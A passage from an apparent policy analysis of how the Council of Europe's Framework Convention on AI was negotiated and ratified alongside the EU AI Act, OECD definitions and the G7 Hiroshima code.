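### How deliberate the delay was, and how long

Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank, has published the most detailed account of the talks, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025). He wrote that Commission officials "purposefully slowed" the negotiations until they had their mandate, citing two of the study's seven interviews from July and August 2025, one with a civil-society representative and one with a Commission representative. He also wrote that the EU delayed the talks until the AI Act had advanced far enough for the Commission to obtain a mandate, citing the same Commission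 representative, a government negotiator and a member of the committee's bureau. Four of the seven interviewees therefore support the claim that the EU caused a delay, and two support the claim that it did so on purpose.

The Commission interview is the most valuable of these because an official has little reason to falsely accuse colleagues of deliberately delaying the talks. But Hoxtell paraphrased it nearly three years after the events and did not separate the official's statements from those of the civil-society representative.

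The documents also allow a milder reading. The ministers did not order a binding treaty until the end of June 2022, and the Commission asked for its mandate seven weeks later, in mid-August. It later thanked EU governments for their swift progress. The 27 governments took three months to agree on negotiating directives, which does not look like stalling. The stronger evidence of intent to delay is that, in the meantime, the Commission insisted that member states stay silent and suggested that the committee start with the easier provisions.

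The length of the delay depends on how it is measured. The plenary was postponed by seven weeks. If every session before April 2023 counts as lost, the delay is nearly five months, but that is too high because negotiators had to draft the final clauses at some point. The committee finished the text in March 2024, four months after the ministers' deadline of 15 November 2023 for the draft. The ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, six months after that deadline.

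The Commission caused only part of the delay. In January 2023, after the pause had ended, a Council of Europe director told the committee that negotiations would still end by September, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session. But at the plenary of 31 May to 2 June, officials said that work would continue into early 2024. Many delegations complained that the issues were complex and the meetings too few, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that plenary. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gave much the same explanation in *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading* (2023).

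Journalists gave the EU's calendar more weight. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the committee had cancelled the September plenary at which it was meant to endorse the final text, and that the treaty's timeline was now "fully aligned with the AI Act". The two instruments' dates are indeed close together from that summer on.

| Date | Treaty | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Preparatory committee consults on possible contents | Commission proposes the law |
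| April 2022 | Negotiating committee first meets | Parliament and Council of the EU work on their positions |
| September 2022 | EU delegation says it cannot yet take positions | Same stage |
| June 2023 | First reading ends on 2 June | Parliament adopts its position on 14 June |
| December 2023 | Committee publishes the second-reading text on 18 December | Parliament and Council of the EU reach a political agreement |
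| March 2024 | Committee finishes the text | Parliament approves the law on 13 March |
| May 2024 | Committee of Ministers adopts the treaty on 17 May | Council of the EU adopts the law on 21 May |

The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the treaty four days before EU governments took their final vote on the AI Act. The Parliament and the Council of the EU had settled the Act's content in December 2023. That agreement mattered more than the final vote because it came before the treaty committee's third and final reading, so the Commission entered the last round knowing what its own law would contain. The close timing does not prove that anyone arranged it, because both negotiations also had to finish before the European elections of June 2024 or risk new delays on the EU side.

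### National security

The exemption for national security shows the AI Act's influence most directly. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not mention national security. Member states argued that EU law leaves national security to them, and they insisted on a wider exclusion. During this dispute, according to Hoxtell, the Commission did not know what it could say about national security in the treaty talks in Strasbourg.

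The Council of the European Union's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) contains two versions of the mandate. The Czech government, which then chaired the Council's meetings, wrote it as a note dated 7 October. Option A stated that national security was each country's own responsibility and did not require the treaty's scope to match the AI Act's. Option B would have told the Commission to make the scopes match, which meant removing national security from the treaty. The reason given was that the AI Act excluded national security, but in October 2022 only the text that member governments favoured did so, and the Parliament had not yet agreed to that text.

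The decision governments adopted in November uses Option A's wording on national responsibility. In practice both options worked against covering national security, since B would have required the Commission to oppose it and A gave the Commission no clear authority to accept it. Hoxtell's Commission source said the mandate did not allow the Commission to include the subject. In June 2023 Euractiv still described a broad exemption as under discussion. The final AI Act excluded military, defence and national-security purposes, and Article 3 of the treaty also exempts national security.

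US officials had argued that a treaty open to every country should cover security agencies, because governments that abuse human rights would then have to either accept limits on those agencies or stay out. They gave way when it became clear that the EU and other states would not change their position. Civil-society groups did secure a sentence stating the understanding that exempt activities will still respect international law, including human-rights law.

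The order of events may not have decided the outcome. EU governments guarded their control over national security in both negotiations, and would probably have done so if the treaty had come first. The AI Act gave them a finished text to cite and gave the Commission a position it could not bargain away. National delegations negotiating an earlier treaty might have agreed to a narrower national security exemption, but they would have taken instructions from the same governments.

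### Private companies

The EU lost the argument over how the treaty should treat companies. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business group following the talks, told its members in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the zero draft applied to companies, and that it expected each country to decide the exact rules. At the same meeting, some delegations were already arguing that the treaty should deal mainly with public authorities.

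The United States led this group, with support from the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The United States was an observer without a vote, but most governments wanted it to sign. It had no general federal law on AI, and Congress was still debating whether to pass one. The Biden administration could direct federal agencies and set terms for their contractors, but it did not want to promise other countries rules for private companies that Congress had not enacted. So its negotiators offered to accept binding duties on public uses of AI, including work done by contractors, and refused to go further.

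At the plenary of May and June 2023 they proposed an opt-in. The treaty would cover AI used by or on behalf of a government, and each party could declare whether, and how far, it also applied to other private activity. Euractiv noted that countries usually declare which parts of a treaty they will not follow instead. An opt-in would spare a government the embarrassment of publicly exempting its companies. The Commission wanted companies covered by default and later offered an opt-out as a compromise, but this did not break the deadlock, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*.

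The American model prevailed, so each party can choose how to cover private companies, but it must declare its choice and may not ignore the risks those companies create. Hoxtell credits the Commission with securing the duty to declare. He also credits EU resistance for the coverage of contractors, which is less convincing because the United States had been willing to accept that coverage from the beginning.

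The AI Act also probably made the EU more willing to compromise than it would have been if the treaty had been Europe's only planned rule for companies. European companies would have to follow the Act whatever the treaty required, and EU officials knew that complying with it would also satisfy the treaty. A weak treaty would therefore change little within the EU. Countries without an AI law of their own had the most to lose from a weak text. Many member states, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred a text that many countries would join to an ambitious one with few parties, and the Commission came to accept that wider membership required flexibility.

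### The cases for and against waiting

The Commission based its case on consistency, since the two texts overlapped heavily in scope and content. A treaty binds the EU's institutions once the EU joins it, so a conflict could have forced the EU to amend the AI Act soon after passing it. There was also a democratic argument, which the Commission did not press. If national officials had settled the main questions in confidential meetings in Strasbourg, the European Parliament would have had less freedom to decide them in public.

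Civil-society groups replied that the two texts had different purposes. They argued that the AI Act regulates a market and that economic ministries negotiated it, while the ministries responsible for fundamental rights worked on the treaty. They thought that "aligning" the two would reduce the Council of Europe's role. They added that almost half of the Council of Europe's members are outside the EU and would not get the AI Act's protections at home. Global Partners Digital quoted Gregor Strojin, a vice-chair of the committee, arguing against delay: "No regulation is regulation already." In January 2023, after the pause ended, Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) asked negotiators to treat the preparatory committee's 2021 report as the minimum for the new text.

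The joint statement warned of a massive delay if the Commission could not negotiate until the AI Act was finished, but EU governments granted the mandate more than a year before then. The risk of moving first was also smaller than the Commission's argument implied. The zero draft already contained a clause letting EU countries apply EU law in their relations with one another. This would have prevented many of the conflicts the Commission worried about, but not all, since the EU would still have had obligations to the treaty's other parties.

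For people outside the EU, the four-month delay was a modest loss, because the treaty binds no one until it is ratified. The political timing may have mattered more. Hoxtell found that early enthusiasm for binding international rules gave way to concerns about economic competition and national security. The United States signed in September 2024, two months before Donald Trump's election, and Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. The original schedule would have given governments a few more months while support for binding rules was stronger, but there is no evidence in the record that the United States would have ratified in that time.

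An earlier treaty probably would not have been much stronger on companies either. The United States objected from the start, for reasons unrelated to the AI Act's timetable. Negotiators could have written a stricter text without the United States at any date, but most European governments chose not to. The zero draft is weak evidence of what those governments would have agreed to in 2022, because it was the chair's proposal and EU members had not been allowed to comment on it.

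The stronger argument against the delay is that an earlier treaty draft could have influenced the AI Act. Human-rights groups considered the Act's protections inadequate, and members of the European Parliament could have cited a draft with broader rights while they could still amend the law. On the original schedule, the treaty text would have been ready about three weeks before the political agreement on the Act. That left very little time to change such a large law, but drafts and agreed chapters would have been available for months before. The committee instead finished three months after the Act's content had been fixed.

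## How control over ratification keeps the treaty out of force

The Framework Convention has 21 signatories but only one of the five ratifications it needs. Under Article 30, at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. Three months must then pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), an official commentary on the text, describes the three-member requirement as the organisation's normal practice.

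The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification of 15 May 2026 counts towards the five, because Article 30 allows the EU to sign and refers to "five signatories", not five states. It does not count towards the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The fourth could come from a non-member country such as Japan or Canada.

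### Who is left to ratify

The EU's exclusive external competence prevents 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members from ratifying on their own, which leaves 19 that can. Fifteen of these have signed, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey. The table uses the signatures and ratifications recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database as of 23 October 2026.

| Group | Number | Signed | Ratified | Counts towards the five? | Counts towards the three? |
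|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe members in the EU | 27 | 0 | 0 | Only with EU authorisation | Only with EU authorisation |
| Other states that helped draft the treaty | 11 | 5 | 0 | Yes | No |

No further ratification had been reported by 5 December 2026. The treaty could enter into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest, if all four missing ratifications arrived before the end of December. If the last one came in January, the date would be 1 May. Four governments are unlikely to finish so quickly.

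Cutting the number of eligible members from 46 to 19 could make it much less likely that at least three ratify in a given year. Suppose that each eligible member has a one-in-ten chance of ratifying that year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least three ratify is then about 85 per cent with 46 eligible members and about 30 per cent with 19. This is only a rough illustration, because the one-in-ten figure is invented and governments in reality watch one another.

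However, the EU's control over its own members does not explain why none of the other 19 has ratified. Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and the United Kingdom could bring the treaty into force without any other country, and they do not need the EU's permission.

Some of these countries may have their own reasons to wait for the EU. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's internal market, and seven other signatories, including Ukraine and Albania, are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act before joining. These governments might prefer to see the Act's final shape before passing laws to carry out the treaty, though none is known to have given this as a reason.

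Some websites wrongly report that the treaty came into force in 2025. In August 2025, Werner (2024) updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* to give 1 November that year as the entry-into-force date. The update listed the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the countries that had ratified the treaty, although France had not signed it.

To enter into force on 1 November, the treaty would have needed its fifth ratification in July. *CoE Ratifications*, a table by the European criminal-law journal eucrim, lists other treaty actions up to 31 July 2025 but only signatures for this treaty. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that no state had ratified.

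### One accession for 27 countries

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which national ministers adopted on 21 April, keeps EU member states out of the treaty. The ministers reasoned that the treaty largely coincides with the AI Act and other EU laws, so the EU has exclusive competence and "only the Union should become a party".

In 2022 the member governments left open whether the EU alone had power over the whole treaty. By 2026 they had accepted the Commission's view that it did. The AI Act had become law in the meantime, which made that view easier to defend.

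The alternative was a "mixed" agreement, which both the EU and its member states join, as with the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women. Spain's ratification would then have counted towards both the five ratifications the treaty needs and the three that must come from Council of Europe members. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) rejected this option because of the overlap with the AI Act.

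The member governments gave up their separate places in this treaty, but ministers tried to limit the precedent. For any amendment to the treaty and any future agreement, including one on AI, the decision calls for a new assessment of whether the EU, its members or both should act.

EU member states also restricted what the Commission can do on their behalf. It should not discuss or take a position on national security in the Conference of the Parties, where those who have joined the treaty will meet to oversee it. Each member state may send one representative, but only as part of the EU delegation. EU countries will therefore have no voice in the Conference, either separately or through the Commission, on the treaty's requirement that security activities respect international law.

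### The dispute over 27 votes

Joining as a single party might also leave the EU with only one vote in the Conference. The Council of the EU's decision therefore sets a goal of 27 votes, one for each member state. The Commission would cast them all after agreeing a position with the governments.

These votes could influence what the treaty means in practice, because many of its duties are broad and the Conference can recommend how to interpret them. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, these recommendations are not binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith.

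With 27 votes, the EU would hold a simple majority in the early Conference. If the treaty entered into force with the EU and four other parties, the EU would have 27 of 31 votes. If all 21 signatories joined, it would have 27 of 47. It would lose its majority only when 27 other states had joined, and only 20 others have signed. With only one vote, the EU would have one of five at the start and one of 21 if every signatory joined.

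The EU's best argument for having 27 votes in the Conference is that its members make up 27 of the Council of Europe's 46. But those 27 governments can disagree with one another there, whereas the Commission would cast all their votes in the Conference the same way. The treaty is also open to countries outside the Council of Europe, such as Japan and Uruguay, which have no reason to accept its membership as the basis for allocating votes. Opponents can also cite the official commentary, which describes the Conference as ensuring "equal participation of all Parties".

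The parties have to settle the question by consensus when they adopt the Conference's rules of procedure, which they must do within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force. Consensus here means no party maintains an objection, so Iceland could block a rule giving the EU 27 votes, and the EU could block a rule giving it only one.

If the EU cannot get 27 votes, the decision calls on the Commission to propose that member states join alongside the EU. EU law permits this, because the EU can authorise its members to act even in a field where it has sole power. The threat should give other parties a reason to compromise, since refusing the EU 27 votes could bring in 27 more states with a vote each. But those states would first have to ratify at home, which could take years, and a government that wanted to limit the EU's influence might welcome the delay.

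The fallback, which might let member states ratify, also comes too late to help the treaty reach its threshold. It applies only if the EU fails to get its 27 votes in the Conference, and the Conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force. Even if the treaty entered into force on 1 April 2027, the earliest possible date, the parties would have until the following spring to agree on the rules.

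The decision does not guarantee that the Commission will make the proposal, because the fallback appears in the recitals, the introductory part of an EU law, which explain its reasons but do not themselves create legal duties. The decision also leaves open whether the EU would keep a vote of its own if its member states joined.

### EU law between EU countries

Article 27(2) of the treaty requires parties that are EU members to apply EU rules to one another on subjects the treaty covers. Lawyers call this a disconnection clause, because it partly separates a group of countries from the treaty in their dealings with one another. If France, Germany and Switzerland were all parties, France and Germany would settle a disagreement about an AI system sold across their border under the AI Act, but the treaty would apply in full to the same disagreement between France and Switzerland.

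The clause does not let EU rules undermine the treaty's object and purpose or reduce what EU countries owe to parties outside the EU. Its second half extends the arrangement to other parties bound by EU rules. The official commentary explains this extension by those parties' participation in the EU's internal market, so it could cover Norway.

The clause covers less than it might seem to, because it suits trade rules, which create obligations between countries, better than human-rights rules, which mostly concern how a state treats people on its own territory. When a French authority uses AI to assess a resident's benefit claim, the important relationship is between the resident and the French state rather than between France and Germany.

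For now, no EU member state is a party, so the clause has no "mutual relations" between such parties to govern. According to the commentary, it also applies to relations between member states and the EU's own institutions, but its main purpose depends on countries such as France joining.

This weakens the consistency argument for keeping them out, because the negotiators had already written a rule for their participation. Some risk of conflict would have remained, since France and the Commission could have interpreted France's duties to Switzerland differently.

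### How a delay to the AI Act becomes a delay to the treaty

Article 3 of the Council of the EU's decision requires the EU to implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The treaty gives parties two options for covering private companies. In its declaration, the EU chose the one that is more demanding on paper, applying the treaty's own principles and obligations, but it tied that commitment to the AI Act as well.

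When the EU postpones duties under the Act, it also postpones part of the treaty's practical effect on companies in the EU. Neither the decision nor the declaration states this, but both strongly imply it. The AI Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk uses, which include deciding who gets a loan. The treaty requires parties to provide for assessments of risks to human rights, and for people to receive enough information to challenge important decisions. A bank in Italy that uses AI to assess borrowers will not have to follow the Act's detailed version of these safeguards until the new dates.

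The delay affects only part of the treaty's protection. Data-protection and anti-discrimination law still apply to the bank, and the EU's declaration mentions other EU law as a further means of implementing the treaty. The Act's bans on certain uses are already in force. The gap has no effect under the treaty until the treaty enters into force. If that happens before the postponed duties apply, the EU will have promised other countries protections that its main law for providing them does not yet require.

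The postponement would not excuse the EU from its treaty obligations, because under general treaty law a party cannot use its own legislation to justify failing to perform a treaty. Switzerland, if it had ratified, could therefore object that the EU was not addressing the risks from private companies. It could only press the complaint weakly, because Article 29 provides only for negotiation or other peaceful means that both sides accept. The EU would also have up to two years after becoming a party to submit its first report on what it had done.

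The word "exclusively" also matters for EU member states. A government that thought the delay too long could not easily pass its own AI law and justify it as implementing the treaty, because the AI Act already leaves limited room for national rules and the decision reserves implementation of the treaty to EU law. The EU has therefore pre-empted a possible national response to its own delay.

### The case for a single accession

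The main advantage of the EU's approach is that, once the treaty is in force, a single ratification will apply it throughout the EU, within the EU's powers, including in countries whose parliaments might never have ratified it. A reluctant government could not stop the EU from joining, because the Council of the EU needed only a qualified majority, a weighted majority of the member states. The Commission made its proposal in June 2025, the European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026, and the EU finished the process less than a year after the proposal.

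Separate ratifications by EU members might have been much slower. Eucrim's table shows that 21 EU countries signed the cybercrime convention's second protocol between 2022 and 2024, but it lists no ratifications by any of them up to July 2025. This suggests that letting EU members ratify the AI treaty would not have guaranteed three quick ratifications.

A single accession also gives companies one set of rules. If all 27 countries joined separately, each would have to declare how it covered private companies. Germany might apply the treaty's obligations directly while Poland took other measures, and a company selling recruitment software in both countries would have to work out whether its duties differed. The AI Act applies in both countries and would remove many of these differences, but a single declaration removes the remaining uncertainty about what each government has promised.

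The EU could have these benefits without keeping every member state out until the dispute over votes is settled. The Council of the EU could authorise a few willing governments to ratify now, with the same declaration on companies and a duty to follow common EU positions. Four of them, together with the EU, would meet the threshold without any ratification from outside the EU. These governments would still need approval at home, and the EU would lose some of its bargaining power over the 27 votes, because part of its fallback would already have happened.

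## How texts are made to match

The EU and the Council of Europe avoided one possible conflict by defining an AI system in almost the same words, which both took from the OECD. The definition matters because the duties that follow apply only to software that meets it. With two different definitions, a Swiss company's product might have been an AI system under the treaty but ordinary software under the AI Act.

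### One definition in three texts

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI as software made with techniques listed in an annex, including machine learning, statistics and logic-based methods. In a digital-rights group's newsletter, *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, Ceraulo and Reis (2023) called the definition one of the most contentious issues in the negotiations. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act* (2023), a law firm's summary, reports that national governments worried the definition would cover traditional software. The governments narrowed it to machine learning and logic- or knowledge-based approaches. In spring 2023, the European Parliament moved closer to the OECD's broader wording.

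The OECD revised its own definition that November, and the AI Act and the Framework Convention both followed the new version.

| Element | OECD, November 2023 | AI Act | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | "machine-based system" | Same | Same |
| Purpose | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Same | Same |
| What it does | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same | Same |
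| Effect | "can influence" its environment | "can influence" | "may influence" |
| Autonomy | Separate sentence: systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | Part of the test: "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Same as OECD |
| Adaptiveness | Separate sentence: systems vary in this too | "may exhibit adaptiveness" | Same as OECD |

The difference on autonomy matters most legally. In the OECD text and the treaty, the sentence on autonomy describes how AI systems differ. In the AI Act, autonomy is part of the test for what counts as an AI system, and the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude systems that work only with full manual human involvement. A company can therefore argue that its system falls outside the AI Act because it lacks autonomy, an argument that isn't available under the treaty, though few systems that infer their own outputs have no autonomy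 at all. None of the three texts requires a system to keep adapting after release, and the change from "can" to "may" has no obvious legal effect.

The same words also have different effects in the treaty and the AI Act. The treaty covers only activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its parties may define AI more precisely in their own laws if they do not narrow the treaty's scope, according to the Council of Europe's official commentary (2024). EU member states cannot adjust the AI Act's definition, and most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is used for.

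### Who asked for the revision

When OECD ministers adopted the AI principles in 2019, they told a committee to report on them within five years. While preparing that report, member countries agreed to update the definition of an AI system "urgently", without waiting for the rest, according to the OECD's explanation of the change. The explanation gives technical reasons, such as covering systems that produce text and images, and a strategic one, aligning with rule-making in the EU and Japan. It carries a disclaimer that it may not reflect the OECD's official views, but the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also describes a "window of opportunity" in 2023 and says that one of the edits was made partly to align with other international processes.

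Meanwhile, EU governments were waiting for the OECD to revise its definition of AI. In July 2023 Spain, which was chairing the Council of the EU, listed waiting as an option, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*. Ceraulo and Reis reported growing support for this option among national governments. Negotiators then stopped discussing the definition until the OECD had finished, according to the news article *OECD's Revised AI Definition*. The OECD committee approved the new wording on 16 October and the OECD's governing council adopted it on 8 November, four weeks before the EU's decisive round of talks on 6 December.

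These documents show that the OECD hurried and that alignment with the EU was one of its aims. They attribute the request to the member countries together, without naming a government, and they do not show that anyone chose 8 November to suit the December talks. However, 22 of the OECD's 38 members in 2023 were EU countries, so the governments approving the revision at the OECD included many that were waiting for it in the EU.

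The EU also seems to have influenced the OECD. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note sent to EU ambassadors on 24 November, sets the earlier drafts of the AI Act side by side. The Commission's 2021 text already listed "content" among a system's outputs. The governments' version of December 2022 used "infers" and mentioned inputs, and the Parliament's version of June 2023 had "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". The OECD's revision that November included all of these, and of its new elements only adaptiveness was missing from the earlier EU drafts.

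Members of the Parliament had tried to anticipate the OECD's revision and may have known what was coming, so the order of the drafts does not prove that the OECD copied them. Karathanasis's *Defining AI Systems* (2023) found that the Parliament's version lacked four ideas in the new OECD text: inference, input, content and adaptiveness. The governments' version already included the first three. Each side could therefore accept the OECD's wording without giving in to the other's.

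### Two ways to assess harm to rights

The match is much looser for impact assessments, in which an organisation works out how an AI system might harm people's rights. The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted a method for this, called HUDERIA, in November 2024. The organisation first examines the system and its setting to decide how much further study is needed, then consults people the system may affect. Next, it rates possible harms by their scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and finally it plans how to reduce them. It is supposed to repeat these steps as the system changes. HUDERIA is optional guidance for carrying out the treaty.

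The AI Act's fundamental-rights assessment is a legal duty, but it applies to fewer organisations than the Parliament proposed. The Parliament wanted every organisation using a high-risk system to carry one out and to give affected groups six weeks to comment, while the governments' position had no such duty. In November 2023 Spain told the other governments that some form of assessment was "absolutely necessary" for a deal and proposed a "light" version. This would cover only public bodies and private providers of public services, skip matters already covered by other assessments, and replace the consultation with a notice to the authorities.

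The final law broadly follows that plan, but it also covers organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who may be harmed and how, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong.

A city welfare office could use much of the same work for both assessments, though only HUDERIA calls for consulting claimants. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to carry out the fundamental-rights assessment, although the AI Act treats hiring as high-risk and imposes other duties. HUDERIA has no such limit, because the treaty has no list of high-risk uses. Stoyanova argues that the treaty lacks a list because it is more general, and that its obligations are not necessarily weaker as a result. HUDERIA's practical effect will depend largely on whether governments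 require anyone to use it.

### A tenfold difference in computing power

Negotiators can choose their own figure even when they have a recent one to copy, as computing thresholds show. Developers measure the computing used to train a model in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Parliament's draft of the AI Act at the time referred only to a "very high threshold". In December the EU's negotiators settled on 10²⁵, a tenth of the American figure.

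Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That is above the EU threshold, which therefore covered a model already on sale, but below the threshold in the American order, which was aimed at larger future models.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it with a law. California wrote the threshold of 10²⁶ operations into its own law on frontier models that September. If a start-up trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it in both the EU and California, the AI Act requires it to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but it has none of the duties of a frontier developer under California's law.

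Matching the two figures would remove only part of the difference between the regimes, because the figures also have different legal effects. In the EU, passing the threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it is capable enough, and it can change the threshold without a new law. California's figure is part of the definition of a frontier model, and the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

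### Why companies wanted matching text

A company that sells the same program in several countries would prefer to decide only once whether it counts as AI. In the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (Insurance Europe, 2023), published that February, 14 industry associations, including those for carmakers, software companies and medical-device makers, asked for a definition "in line with OECD work" that left out "non-AI tools". They also asked the EU to avoid duties that competed with existing laws. Two months later, members of the European Parliament aligned their definition with the OECD's, as several industry bodies had requested, according to Mangin's *'AI Act', MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*.

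Companies got most of what they wanted on the definition of AI. The AI Act uses the OECD's words, and its introductory text excludes software that only follows rules written by people. California's law on frontier models uses similar wording. A company can therefore reuse much of its legal analysis, although the associations do not quantify the saving.

A shared definition saves companies less work when the duties attached to it differ. *45 Industry Associations Sign a Joint Statement to boost Europe's AI Competitiveness* (2026) reported that in March 2026, two years after the Parliament approved the AI Act, DIGITALEUROPE and 44 other associations were still warning of overlapping rules and duplicated compliance work. Businesses have good reason to object to doing the same assessment twice, but making rules match can also weaken them. If the EU raised its computing threshold to California's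 figure, companies would have one threshold to follow, but models between the two figures would lose the AI Act's automatic presumption of systemic risk.

### What copying costs

A body that copies a definition also copies its unclear parts. In the OECD's definition of AI, the difficult word is "infers". Suppose a tax office uses a program with hundreds of rules, all written by its staff. The OECD's explanation counts rules supplied by people among a system's inputs, which suggests that such a program might qualify as AI. But the treaty's commentary contrasts AI with simpler software that runs on rules defined solely by people, and the AI Act's introductory text makes the same exclusion. EU negotiators settled the Act's content three months before the OECD published its full explanatory memorandum in March 2024 (OECD, 2024), so the EU adopted the word before the OECD had finished explaining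 it.

Exemptions can also pass from one text to another, as the dispute over national security showed, and a later body can narrow them. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The treaty has a similar exemption, but it does not apply when testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Both texts also exempt national defence, but the treaty's drafters took their wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, not from the AI Act.

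Keeping the texts matched is harder than matching them once, because each is changed by a different procedure. The OECD took only 23 days to go from committee approval to adoption. The Commission could have updated its original list of techniques itself, but EU legislators moved the definition into the main text of the AI Act, where only a new law can change it. Every party to the treaty must accept any amendment to it.

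The OECD lists the United States among the jurisdictions that use its definition, but Congress copied the 2019 version, including the phrase "human-defined objectives", into a 2020 law. The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, but that did not change the American law. The EU has adhered to the OECD principles, as Hoxtell notes, so after another revision it might likewise endorse one definition internationally while enforcing an older one at home.

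The AI Omnibus does not seem to have opened a gap of this kind, since the Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not change the definition of an AI system. It did open a gap in timing, because the fundamental-rights assessment is one of the high-risk duties that the EU postponed. A welfare office in Lisbon can use HUDERIA now, but it will not have to carry out the AI Act's assessment until the new date.

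### Whether matching saved time

The EU talks provide the best evidence that matching saved time. In July 2023 Ceraulo and Reis described the Parliament's and governments' definitions as substantially different and expected difficult negotiations. The note of 24 November, 16 days after the OECD's decision, marked a compromise text as ready for confirmation. The definition was not among the twelve topics left for the December round.

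The process was slower than sixteen days suggests, because EU officials had seen the OECD's new wording in mid-October and had been putting off the subject since the summer. The wait probably did not delay the AI Act, as negotiators had many other disputes to settle that autumn. Several, including the rules for general-purpose models, were still open in late November.

The evidence that using the OECD definition sped up the treaty is weaker. Japan, Canada and the United States had already accepted the wording at the OECD, so they had little reason to reopen it in the treaty negotiations. But the drafting sessions were confidential, as Stoyanova notes, so outsiders cannot tell how long it would have taken to agree on a definition without the OECD's. A shared definition also could not settle the treaty's hardest disputes, which were about private companies and national security.

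Matching probably saved a few negotiating sessions on one article in each text, not months. The fundamental-rights assessment is a rough comparison, because EU negotiators had no agreed outside text to borrow for it. Twelve days before the December round, Spain was still asking other governments whether they could accept even the light version. Part of the difference is that an assessment costs public bodies and companies money, which would have made it harder to agree on anyway.

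## How voluntary codes come before binding rules

Governments can agree on a voluntary code in months, while a binding law on the same subject may take years. The G7 issued the Hiroshima code in October 2023, while EU negotiators were still arguing over the AI Act. An early code could displace the law or prepare for it, which is close to Floridi's distinction between substitute and preparatory soft law. Within seven months, people negotiating the AI Act had used the G7's work in both ways.

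### What the G7 agreed in five months

The G7 set up the Hiroshima process at its summit on 19 May 2023, and its leaders endorsed its code of conduct on 30 October, according to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023). By then the AI Act had been a proposal for two and a half years. The G7 could move faster partly because no parliament had to approve its text and partly because it could draw on earlier work. On 31 May Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, announced that the EU and the United States would draft a voluntary code and jointly propose it to G7 leaders, as Inside Privacy (2023) reported. In July several American companies made safety pledges at the White House. One of them, Inflection AI, welcomed the G7 code as an extension of those pledges to other countries (*We welcome the G7 Hiroshima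 Code of Conduct*).

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. Developers should test their systems before release and at other stages, using their own staff and independent outsiders. The tests should cover dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. After release, developers should watch for misuse, publish reports on what each significant new system can and cannot do, and share information about incidents with governments and other companies. They should also protect model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) from theft. The remaining actions deal with risk-management policies, watermarks on AI-generated content, safety research, global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal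 data and copyright.

The code has no threshold for what counts as an advanced system, no minimum amount of testing and no penalty. Many of its actions apply only "where appropriate", so each company decides how much to do.

### The code as a stopgap

Vestager presented a voluntary code as a stopgap. She expected the AI Act to take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which she called "obviously way too late", according to The New Daily's *‘We need to act now’* (2023). At the same meeting, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said there was almost always a gap between a technology's first effects on people and the laws that deal with them, according to Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023).

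Her forecast was about right. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply 26 months after she spoke, and the Commission could fine companies for breaching them 12 months after that. Developers had the Hiroshima code for 21 months before the EU's binding duties applied.

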